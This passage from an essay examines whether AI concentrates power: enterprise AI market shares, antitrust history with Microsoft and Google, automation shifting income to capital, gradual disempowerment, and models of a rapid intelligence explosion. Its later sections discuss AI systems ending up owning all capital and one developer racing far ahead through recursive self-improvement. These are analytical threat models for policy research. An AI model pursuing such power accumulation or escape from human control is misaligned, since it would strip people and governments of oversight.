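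This result is theoretical, and Korinek and Vipra are more doubtful. They think user data isn't the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a firm that is behind can catch up if additional data soon stops helping much. AI also lacks most of the network effects that protect a social network, since one ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else joins. They do identify another feedback loop, in which a laboratory uses its best model to build the next one, but that kind of self-reinforcing lead is part of the rapid takeoff scenario.

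Firms that own the chips and data centres might gain control of the AI market more easily than firms that only make models. Korinek and Vipra report an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips on which most developers train their models. Google designs its own chips, and Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while also developing competing models. Such a cloud company could raise a rival's costs or leave it short of computing power. A firm that owns the whole supply chain can also charge lower prices, because separate suppliers would each add their own markup. But a new developer might have to buy computing power, its most important input, from a competitor.

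### Who has the market now

Three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that US enterprises use through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), which credits the figure to Menlo Ventures. An API lets a company's own software send requests to a model. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, and he uses the figure to argue for such models.

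The figure comes from Menlo's *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Menlo surveyed 495 US decision-makers in November 2025, asking how much of their AI work each model did. It then gave more weight to companies with larger AI operations and compared the results with published financial figures. It estimated Anthropic's share of spending at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, although the report also calls these shares usage. The survey was more than nine months old when Kostanyan's article appeared.

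Menlo's newer survey makes the market look more concentrated. By Yue's account, the same three companies now receive 95% of API spending, with 55% going to Anthropic and 31% to OpenAI. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a complete monopoly. The three companies' shares give about 2,770 for 2025 and 4,070 for 2026. US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Both surveys are too imprecise to put much weight on the exact numbers, but the increase is large.

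It is harder to say who leads. The venture capital firm a16z found early in 2026 that OpenAI received more than half of large companies' spending on models. The Decoder pointed out that a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each of these two investors has published a survey that ranks a company it has invested in first. They asked different people about different kinds of spending, so their results could differ without either having falsified anything.

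Ramp, a business payments company, tracks AI adoption through transactions instead of survey answers. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment to an AI provider during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). A business that pays for one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. Anthropic first passed OpenAI on this measure in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), and was still slightly ahead in September figures quoted by Big Technology. But OpenAI led clearly when VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly used to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

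This leaves out most of the effect of cheap open-weight models. Developers measure and charge for AI use in tokens, which are fragments of text. In Menlo's 2026 survey, open-weight models' share of the tokens US enterprises used rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, so 19% of the tokens should account for about 4% of the spending. When a company moves work to a cheaper open model, the market looks more concentrated in dollars, even though the company has become less dependent on the leading firms.

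The shift was much larger on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many different models. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek took the lead. People use OpenRouter because they want to switch easily, and many are independent developers or work at start-ups. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that only 6.4% of the businesses paying for AI used such routing services. OpenRouter's figures are therefore weak evidence of what large companies do, but they show how quickly customers can leave when switching is easy.

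| What was measured | Whom it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on APIs, late 2025 (Tully and colleagues) | 495 US decision-makers | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% |
| Spending on APIs, September 2026 (Yue) | Nearly 400 US decision-makers | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% |
| Spending on models, early 2026 (a16z) | 100 executives at large companies | OpenAI about 56% |
| Businesses making any payment, September 2026 (Big Technology) | US businesses that use Ramp | Anthropic 43.8%, OpenAI 40.6% |
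| Main platform for agents, August 2026 (Marshall) | 162 enterprises | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% |
| Use on OpenRouter, June 2026 (Dawn) | Developers who route requests between models | The three together 33% |

The AI market is an oligopoly, with a few companies taking most of the money. Only Menlo's 2026 survey and a16z's give any developer more than half the market, at 55% and about 56%, and each of these investors owns part of the developer that leads its survey.

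### Changing leaders and falling prices

OpenAI once looked much closer to a monopoly than any firm does today. Its GPT-4 had a significant technical lead in September 2023. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted sixteen laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4.

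First place also changed hands at least four times in about eight months on a public leaderboard where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Anthropic briefly took the lead from OpenAI in March 2024, and Google took it in August, but OpenAI recovered it each time. The gaps were small. OpenAI's best model had only a 55% chance of beating Google's on a given request. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place seventeen months after he founded it, although few newcomers have as much money as he does.

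The lead in AI kept changing hands. According to Tully and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led most of the major tests apart from one for programming when it was released in November 2025, and a week later Anthropic extended its advantage in programming with Claude Opus 4.5. They estimate that OpenAI's share of enterprise spending had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%. This is evidence against the theory that user data entrenches a leader, because OpenAI lost its lead in business spending even though it had the best-known product.

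Prices have fallen too. OpenAI cut its price for generating a given amount of text by 92% within twenty months of GPT-4's release. Korinek and Vipra thought competition was close to the textbook case in which rivals undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of one more sale. Ramp's average price per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by September. Some of this drop probably came from businesses choosing cheaper models, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced price cuts.

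Low prices don't rule out a later monopoly. Korinek and Vipra note that many online platforms lost money for years while competing for customers, until most failed and the survivors raised their profits. Investors funded those losses in the hope that their company would survive. The same could happen in AI if training costs outgrow revenue. There are already signs of consolidation. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and signed a $650 million licensing deal, which together gave it much of what it would have got from a takeover.

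A survivor could raise prices only if customers found it hard to leave, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2025) reports a mid-2025 Menlo survey in which only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year. But companies can try a second provider without dropping the first. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, found that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier, though he notes that they may only be testing a second supplier before settling on one. Agents could make it harder to leave, since a company that builds its procedures around one platform has to rebuild them if it moves.

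### How well the Windows comparison holds up

Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that people had feared Microsoft would take over the internet, but that Apple and Google caught it "flat-footed". He added that anyone who disliked Windows could use Linux or a pirated copy, and that the government had kept threatening to break Microsoft up.

US courts restrained Microsoft after the Justice Department and a group of states sued it in 1998, when Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. Netscape's web browser worried Microsoft because programs written for a browser might one day run on any operating system. Microsoft used its contracts with computer makers, among other methods, to keep Netscape from reaching users. A trial judge ordered Microsoft split in two in June 2000. A year later, an appeals court overturned the breakup order but upheld the finding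 that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. A settlement then barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that shipped rival software and made it disclose technical information other companies needed to make their programs work with Windows.

Microsoft's challengers grew while it was under legal pressure, and historians and economists still disagree about how much this helped them. Netscape didn't benefit much, since it had already lost most of its market by the time the antitrust case ended. Nobody displaced Windows on the desktop, but Google and Apple overtook Microsoft in search and on phones, where it had no monopoly. The precedent suggests that a software monopoly can lose importance when a new market opens beside it. An AI monopolist might not face this risk if its product could enter each new market first.

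Google, one of the companies that outcompeted Microsoft, later became an illegal monopolist itself, which weakens the comparison further. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in general search, where it handled about 90% of US queries. Google had paid more than $26 billion in 2021 alone to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Users could change the default in seconds, but most didn't. Alexander had cited Google's free search engine as evidence that good software reaches everyone, but Google had a monopoly in search even though its search engine did reach everyone.

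In September 2025, Mehta imposed a milder remedy than the government had asked for. He refused to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser and let Google keep paying for placement. But he barred Google from exclusive contracts, including those for its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. He was cautious partly because AI companies had begun to compete with search engines. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed soon afterwards.

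The case had taken almost five years to get from the complaint to a remedy. In less time than that, OpenAI went from a near-monopoly to second place in Menlo's survey. A court this slow could easily end up regulating a company that had already lost its lead, or give a company that kept its lead five years to use it. Alexander was right that governments act against monopolies, but they act slowly, and neither case ended in a break-up.

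### What an AI monopolist could do that Microsoft could not

Microsoft sold tools for people to work with, but an AI company can sell the work itself, which is a far larger market. Big Technology cites a forecast that worldwide spending on software will be about $1.5 trillion in 2026, while employees in the United States alone earned $15.7 trillion in 2025. Korinek and Vipra write that if AI could do any cognitive job, the market for AI models "would be the entire economy", and whoever dominated it would gain political as well as economic power.

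Such a company could also compete with its own customers. A developer whose model does most of a law firm's work could offer legal services directly, or keep its best model for itself and sell the firm a weaker one. Korinek and Vipra worry about a milder version, in which a developer gives some companies early access. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, giving Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley an advantage over their competitors.

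A developer can also cut off access to a closed model at any moment, because the model runs on the developer's computers. A copy of Windows, by contrast, keeps working even if Microsoft dislikes its owner, and pirates can run it without permission. In June 2026, after the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its strongest models from foreigners, the company took them offline for everyone because it couldn't easily check who its users were. One founder told Dawn that losing the model made him realise "it's almost like a drug". The government caused that interruption, but a monopolist could threaten to cut off access on its own initiative, and the threat would be much stronger if hospitals and ministries depended on its models.

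An AI monopoly could still be reversed today. Customers have alternatives, prices are falling, and a government could regulate a monopolist or force it to deal with competitors. For now, the harms would be those of an ordinary monopoly, namely high prices, unfair treatment of customers and slower innovation. Competition law handles these imperfectly, but well enough to keep the company from gaining permanent power. This would change if a company's lead allowed it to defy the courts, because officials depended on its AI to govern or because no rival could ever catch up. Competition law works only while somebody outside the company is strong enough to enforce it, so a government would have to act before the company became that powerful.

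### Why restrictions usually help the monopolist

Many remedies for monopoly widen access. Mehta ordered Google to share data with its rivals, and Microsoft had to disclose how other software could connect to Windows. For AI, Korinek and Vipra consider data sharing, common API standards that make switching easier, mandatory publication of some research, and rules against discriminating between customers, like those for electricity companies. They also suggest supporting open-source models and giving outsiders quick access to the leading developers' best tools. They attach safety caveats to publishing research and models, because people might misuse them.

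Restricting access favours the largest firm in several ways, one of which is by adding a fixed cost. If two firms each spend $10 billion on training, and a government requires a licence that costs each of them another $1 billion in security and testing, the firm with 100 million customers has to recover another $10 from each customer, while the firm with 10 million has to recover another $100. Exempting small developers would spare them this cost only until they came close to challenging the leader.

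A ban on publishing weights would remove open models, the competitors hardest to drive out of business. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model without paying for its training, so a closed developer can't charge a premium much larger than its model's extra quality is worth to the customer. The ban would end this limit on prices. In Menlo's 2026 survey, Chinese companies received 89% of what US businesses spent on open models, so even a restriction aimed only at foreign models would eliminate most of that competition. Secrecy about research would act more slowly, by giving large groups the advantage Bostrom described.

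Limiting which customers may use the best model also favours some companies over others. Approved companies gain an advantage that smaller or foreign competitors can't buy, and the developer or the government decides who is approved. Approved companies would also have a reason to oppose wider access later.

Restricting only the leading AI companies can weaken a monopoly, as long as their customers have alternatives. The restrictions of June 2026 applied to the strongest closed American models, and Dawn reports that they increased interest in open ones. They can't explain the whole fall in the big laboratories' share on OpenRouter, which was already under pressure, partly because of cost. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that China might not want models as strong as Anthropic's to be open either. If both governments blocked such open models, customers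 would have to return to the few companies with permission to sell.

The fear of a monopoly is therefore a reason to keep AI widely available. A government that restricts access for another reason, such as the risk of weapons, should expect to make the market more concentrated. The government could reduce the damage by requiring the remaining developers to serve similar customers on equal terms, as the law already requires of electricity companies.

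## AI widens the gap between rich and poor

AI could make a few people far richer than everyone else even if no single firm dominated the market. Scott Alexander dismissed this worry because software costs almost nothing to copy. On Slate Star Codex, he accepted that the rich might get premium AIs but joked about a dystopia where "rich people had more power than the rest of us".

He was thinking about the price of using AI, and he may well be right about that. But people can also earn an income from owning it. Suppose a firm replaces an accountant on $60,000 a year with a system that costs $5,000 a year to run, and she can use the same software at home for free. She loses her salary, while the $55,000 the firm saves each year goes to its owners, or to its customers if competition forces prices down. The free software is little use to her unless she finds other work or already owns something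 that pays an income.

### How automation moves income from wages to capital

Economists split national income into the labour share, which workers receive as pay and benefits, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and companies. Most people can work, but many own almost nothing. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold 59% of the wealth and the poorest half hold less than 3%, according to *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

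Suppose everyone earned the same wage and all wealth earned the same return. If labour received 60% of income, the poorest half of households would get about 31% of all income and the richest tenth about 30%. If the labour share fell to 30%, the poorest half would get 17% and the richest tenth 44%. With no labour income, they would get 3% and 59%, the same as their shares of wealth. The economy would then have to be more than ten times as large for the poorest half to receive as much income as before. Actual wages are unequal, so the poorest half starts from less than 31%.

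Machines have been taking over particular tasks for two centuries without this happening, because they also needed people to run them. The question is how easily firms can substitute capital for labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of capital. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives an example in which wages rise 10% relative to equipment costs and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker. In that case σ is 2. If σ is constant and technology otherwise stays the same, then

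capital share ÷ labour share = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is capital per worker and c is a constant. Start with 40% of income going to capital and 60% to labour, and quadruple the capital per worker. If σ is 0.5, the capital share falls to 14%, because there aren't enough workers to make good use of the extra machines and each machine earns much less. If σ is 2, the capital share rises to 57%.

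Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) below 1 in the past. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. AI could push σ above 1 by doing the work that machines used to need people for. A company could then add robots without hiring anyone to run them, which would remove the main force that has kept wages rising along with the stock of machines.

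### How saving widens the gap

Once most income comes from capital, differences in saving also matter much more. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, live entirely on their investments and earn 10% a year. The first saves 80% of its return and the second saves 20%, so their wealth grows at 8% and 2% a year. After 30 years, the first group's wealth has multiplied by about 10.1 (1.08³⁰) and the second's by about 1.8 (1.02³⁰), so the first group holds 85% of the total.

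A tax on capital changes the result, but how much depends on what the government does with the money.

| Tax | First group's share after 30 years | After 60 years | Total wealth after 30 years, compared with no tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97% | |
| 30% of investment income, spent on public services | 77% | 92% | 44% lower |
| 2% of all wealth each year, returned to the two groups in equal halves and kept as capital | 77% | 84% | 5% lower |

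The two taxes have similar effects after 30 years but different effects in the long run. Under the income tax, the first group's wealth still grows at 5.6% a year and the second group's at 1.4%, so the first group's share still approaches 100%, only more slowly. Under the wealth tax, the first group's share never passes 85%, because the annual payment adds proportionally more to the second group's wealth the further that group falls behind. To hold the shares at half each by taxing investment income alone, the government would have to take 75% of the first group's return and none of the second's.

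All these figures assume that nobody saves less because of the tax. They also leave out wages, which let people with no inheritance start saving.

### The case for extreme inequality, and its critics

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, took their title from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when σ was below 1, but that full automation would make him right. By full automation they mean abundant capital and machines that can make every good or an acceptable substitute. They don't say when this will happen.

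The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If capital's share of income rose to 100% and all wealth became equally productive, the income figure would also rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

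The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and better robots don't raise the return on a cheap house. Companies would gain the most, and the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1%. Young AI companies are often private, which shuts out small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. So the rich would probably earn higher returns as well as save more, and both differences would compound.

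Trammell and Patel expect the forces that usually reduce inequality to fail at the same time. New entrepreneurs now displace some old fortunes, but they couldn't do so if AI founded the companies. Poor countries catch up by importing machines for workers who lack them, but having those workers would be no advantage if the machines didn't need them. Without redistribution, "approximately everything" would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the AI transition, or to their heirs.

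Albrecht, an economist, accepts that AI may raise the capital share but doubts that it will reach 100%. That would require humans to be worse value than machines at every task, or capital to grow faster than labour forever. For capital to grow without limit, investors must always earn enough to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's model is better. If it loses 30% a year and investors want another 3%, each additional machine must produce at least 33% of its cost every year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income.

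This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share will vanish, but a capital share of 70% would still be very high by historical standards. In the simplified calculation above, it cuts the poorest 50%'s share of income almost in half. Lower returns would help more, because they slow the compounding. If both groups of savers earned 5% instead of 10%, the first group would hold 71% after 30 years rather than 85%.

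Demand for human work might also survive. If people insist on human nurses, teachers or musicians while everything else gets cheaper, they will spend a growing part of their income on these workers. Trammell and Patel agree that labour's share of income could then rise, and that their conclusion depends on customers accepting machine-made alternatives. But they argue that trying to preserve jobs by steering technology away from replacing people would be futile, because as long as wages keep growing, a machine that can do the work becomes more profitable every year.

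The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, agrees with the essay that inequality would grow without limit if all its assumptions held, but he doubts that humans would still own the capital or that anyone would respect their property rights. If AI systems can own property, they could end up with everything, including the fortunes of today's rich. That would be more a failure to control AI than a problem of inequality between people. He also disputes that inequality is bad in itself, and says he would gladly live in a world where somebody else owned a galaxy if he securely had a thousand times what he has now.

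### Wages, jobs and the labour share so far

US workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Their share peaked at about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which it is less than half. Corporate profits before tax rose to a record 13.2% of domestic income, from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. By another measure, labour's share of national income was 52.8% in the second quarter, also a record low, after decades between 60% and 65%. Barr gave that figure in a November speech at Yale, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. He said that measurement problems account for part of the fall, but that the downward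 trend was clear without them.

Labour's share of income began to decline decades ago, so AI can't have started the decline. Economists blame earlier technology, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very large, productive companies. Part of the fall is also an accounting artefact, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now take their pay as business profits, which the Commerce Department doesn't count as labour income.

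The recent drop has been steeper, and AI may be contributing even though it hasn't replaced many people. Technology companies now earn about 30% of the profits of S&P 500 companies, up from less than 20% before the pandemic, largely because of spending on AI, and they employ few workers relative to their profits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman argues that investment in data centres is crowding out housing and factories, which would have employed more people per dollar. He expects slower wage growth as a result, and possibly falling real wages, but probably no mass unemployment.

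The evidence that AI is already taking jobs is weaker, and most of it concerns young people. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* reports that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found hints in US payroll data of a hiring slowdown for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But the slowdown alone doesn't show that AI caused it, and other research suggests the main cause may be remote work, which makes it harder to train and supervise beginners.

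In a Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested the explanation more directly by looking at which employers had adopted AI chatbots. Early-career employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall. An Australian government report found that employment outcomes for beginners had mostly held up. These results count against AI as the main cause so far. They are weak evidence about systems that can do a whole job, because the chatbots mostly helped people with parts of their jobs.

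Studies suggest that AI narrows differences in workers' performance. When more than 5,000 customer-support agents got an AI assistant, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and experienced agents resolved about 30% more. Guillermo Cruces and colleagues gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem and randomly chose who could use AI. The performance gap between more and less educated people was about three-quarters smaller among those who could use it.

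Both studies measured how well people worked, not who received the extra income. An employer whose novices perform like veterans may pay the novices more or stop paying extra for veterans. Wages could become more equal even as workers' total share of national income falls.

### From wealth to political power

Governments have practical reasons to look after their citizens. They need healthy, educated people to work and pay taxes, and they need soldiers and officials, who can stop a ruler by refusing to carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence has protected people at least as much as elections have. States that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. If most tax revenue comes from AI companies instead, a government loses little when its citizens are unschooled or angry,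 and it has a strong reason to avoid upsetting the companies.

The loss could reinforce itself. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend part of the profit on lobbying and influencing public opinion. If they win favourable rules, they replace more workers, which makes the next campaign easier to fund. Nobody has to plan to seize power, and each step can look like an ordinary business decision. People might even grow richer from dividends or government payments while losing their say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

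*Gradual Disempowerment* is also about humanity losing influence to AI systems, whoever owns them. A related essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, raises the same broader concern, arguing that labour-replacing AI makes existing powers stronger and gives society less incentive to care about people. Such power can take the form of an army or a data centre as well as a large fortune.

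The best evidence is the weak accountability of oil states, which Forethought also cited. Kulveit and colleagues add that these governments can use oil revenue to keep elites and soldiers loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people also keep their political influence in most democracies, although they no longer work. So economic usefulness isn't the only source of political rights, and strong institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. However, neither example is as extreme as full automation. Norway still needs its citizens to run the country, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire.

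*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh because they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness, because a gradual loss gives people time to interrupt the progress. Hindustan Times reports that anger over the cost of living, as prices rose faster than wages, helped the Democrats to big wins in the 2026 US midterm elections. Jason Draho of the bank UBS expects politics to limit how far the labour share can fall. Kulveit and colleagues reply that voters may not coordinate while companies compete to automate and states compete with one another.

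Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. They argue that redistribution should even become easier, since people would no longer need the promise of high pay to work hard, and voters regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also suggest that people whose labour nobody needs could still demand a say in the laws if they were able to cause enough destruction.

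This last suggestion is much weaker than the rest. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment under the essay that biological weapons mostly endanger humans, so they threaten a state less the more it runs on machines. A government that feared its people could cause havoc would also have a reason to watch them closely or reduce their numbers. The people's leverage would also depend on many of them being able to cause a catastrophe, which is the main danger that restricting access to AI is supposed to prevent.

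### Which inequality taxes and shared ownership can correct

One country may still be able to change its distribution of wealth while another with the same distribution cannot. Suppose the richest 1% own 90% of the capital in both. In the first, parliament can raise the tax on capital next year and the courts will enforce it. In the second, the owners finance every major party, the government would go bankrupt if they left, and machines do the work of anyone who strikes. Large fortunes in the first country meet neither of Stead and Hobbs's later conditions for extreme power concentration, since they haven't disempowered the majority and voters can reverse them. In the second country, they may meet both.

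The first country has plenty of remedies. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, preferably combined with heavy taxes on large inheritances and a payment to every child at birth. They would also help small savers pool their money to get the same returns as large investors, and encourage fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. A land tax is attractive because nobody can move land abroad, but it couldn't raise enough because landlords and other owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of income.

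Albrecht warns that a tax on capital can hurt the people it is meant to help. If investors insist on a certain return after tax, they build fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to cover the tax. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. An international agreement would stop capital from moving to another country, but it wouldn't make anyone save. The loss of wages matters most while they are a large part of people's income. Someone who earns only $5,000 a year in wages can lose at most $5,000, and a payment of $20,000 would more than make up for that. A government could therefore start with modest rates and raise them as the labour share of income falls, although a higher tax would still slow growth.

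The form of redistribution affects power as well as income. People who live on a monthly payment depend on whoever controls it, while shareholders have some income of their own and perhaps a vote in the company. Trammell and Patel therefore prefer to spread capital itself. They also mention letting the state own everything and divide the proceeds equally. That would solve the problem of income, but whoever controlled the state would control the whole economy.

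Capital can also escape a tax without political corruption. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, so she puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the lower-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the higher-tax one in around a decade, but at a 100% return this takes less than a year. Today the rest of the world can put pressure on a tax haven because its small population limits its economy. With full automation, the haven might outgrow all other countries combined and become too strong for them to threaten. Poor countries would also have little AI capital of their own to tax. A fair tax in California would help a call-centre worker in Manila only if Americans agreed to share the revenue.

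Ownership is much easier to spread while governments still need workers and their taxes, because people can bargain for a share. If voters wait until wages have almost disappeared, they will have to rely on the owners' goodwill or on institutions the owners haven't yet weakened.

### What free access to models would change

In 2026, Alexander took ownership more seriously than he had in 2015. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that models with open weights are the only kind users can truly own, and that they might determine whether people live as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". But yeomen owned land as well as tools. Someone with a free model still needs chips and electricity to run it, and receives no share of the profits from the data centres, factories and companies that use the same model on a larger scale.

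A translator who downloads an excellent AI model might translate a hundred times as much for a few months and earn more. But her competitors and customers can download it too, so the price of a translation soon falls to roughly what it costs to run the hardware. Readers get cheap translations, but she has to find other work. Having a free copy of the model spares her from paying a monopolist's price for it, but doesn't replace her lost income.

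Free access does reduce inequality in some ways. It helps inexperienced workers, lowers the cost of starting a business, and limits what the owners of closed models can charge. Barr describes a future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and small firms have tools as good as those of large ones. These benefits are greatest while AI assists people. If AI can replace people, making it cheaper may speed up the fall in wages, and the gains will increasingly go to whoever owns the scarce hardware, as Bostrom expected.

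Restricting access wouldn't help the poor either. The approved companies would still automate jobs, their shareholders would still receive the income, and everyone else would lose the cheap tools. A general slowdown in automation could give governments more time to spread ownership, but it would have to bind the leading companies and their largest customers too. Inequality is therefore only a weak reason to favour wide access, because people who download a model gain neither a share of the capital nor the political power to demand one.

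## Rapid takeoff puts one developer far ahead

A company that leads in AI by a few months currently has better products and gains some customers, but its rivals soon catch up. In a rapid takeoff, the same lead could give it AI far beyond anything its rivals or its government had, before either could respond. Alexander trusted governments to restrain an overmighty company, but recognised that they couldn't in a rapid takeoff. The likelihood of this scenario depends mainly on whether AI can make AI research much faster.

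### A simple model of the feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it might not. Better machines do more research, but research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

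The simplest model needs only two quantities. Software efficiency is the amount of AI ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Research effort is the work, by people or by AI, that goes into improving it. Suppose that

efficiency = (all research effort so far)^r

The exponent r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles once. If r is 2, that doubling makes the software four times as efficient.

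Now suppose AI does all the research and the developer has a fixed number of chips. Each time the software's efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1 − r)/r), times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
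|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1 | the same | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If r is above 1, the extra research more than makes up for the harder problems, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress stays steady. If r is below 1, AI still helps, but each improvement takes longer than the last.

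With r at 2, the model implies infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, which is impossible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He thinks those models neglect the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. If developers need at least a month to build and deploy each generation, twenty generations take at least twenty months, however good the software is. But a takeoff could be dangerous long before it approached infinity, and Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

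### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then simulated progress after AI had automated AI research. They gave a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. They also estimated about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress at the recent rate would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. For comparison, three years separated GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, from OpenAI's much stronger o3.

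The inputs to this simulation were largely Davidson and Houlden's own judgements. One reader commented on their paper, worried that people would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. This is a fair objection, because running a model thousands of times shows what its assumptions imply but doesn't support them.

More recent estimates of r are somewhat higher than the break-even value of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of AI research. With those values, each doubling in the simple model would take 11% to 28% less time than the one before. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who wrote the paper, calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

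Much depends on where r falls in that range. In the simple model, the pace of progress is proportional to software efficiency raised to the power (r − 1)/r. A tenfold rise in pace therefore requires software to become about 130 times as efficient if r is 1.9, but a million times as efficient if r is 1.2. Davidson and Houlden assume that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before reaching its limits. At the low end of both ranges, software would reach its limits just as the pace had risen tenfold.

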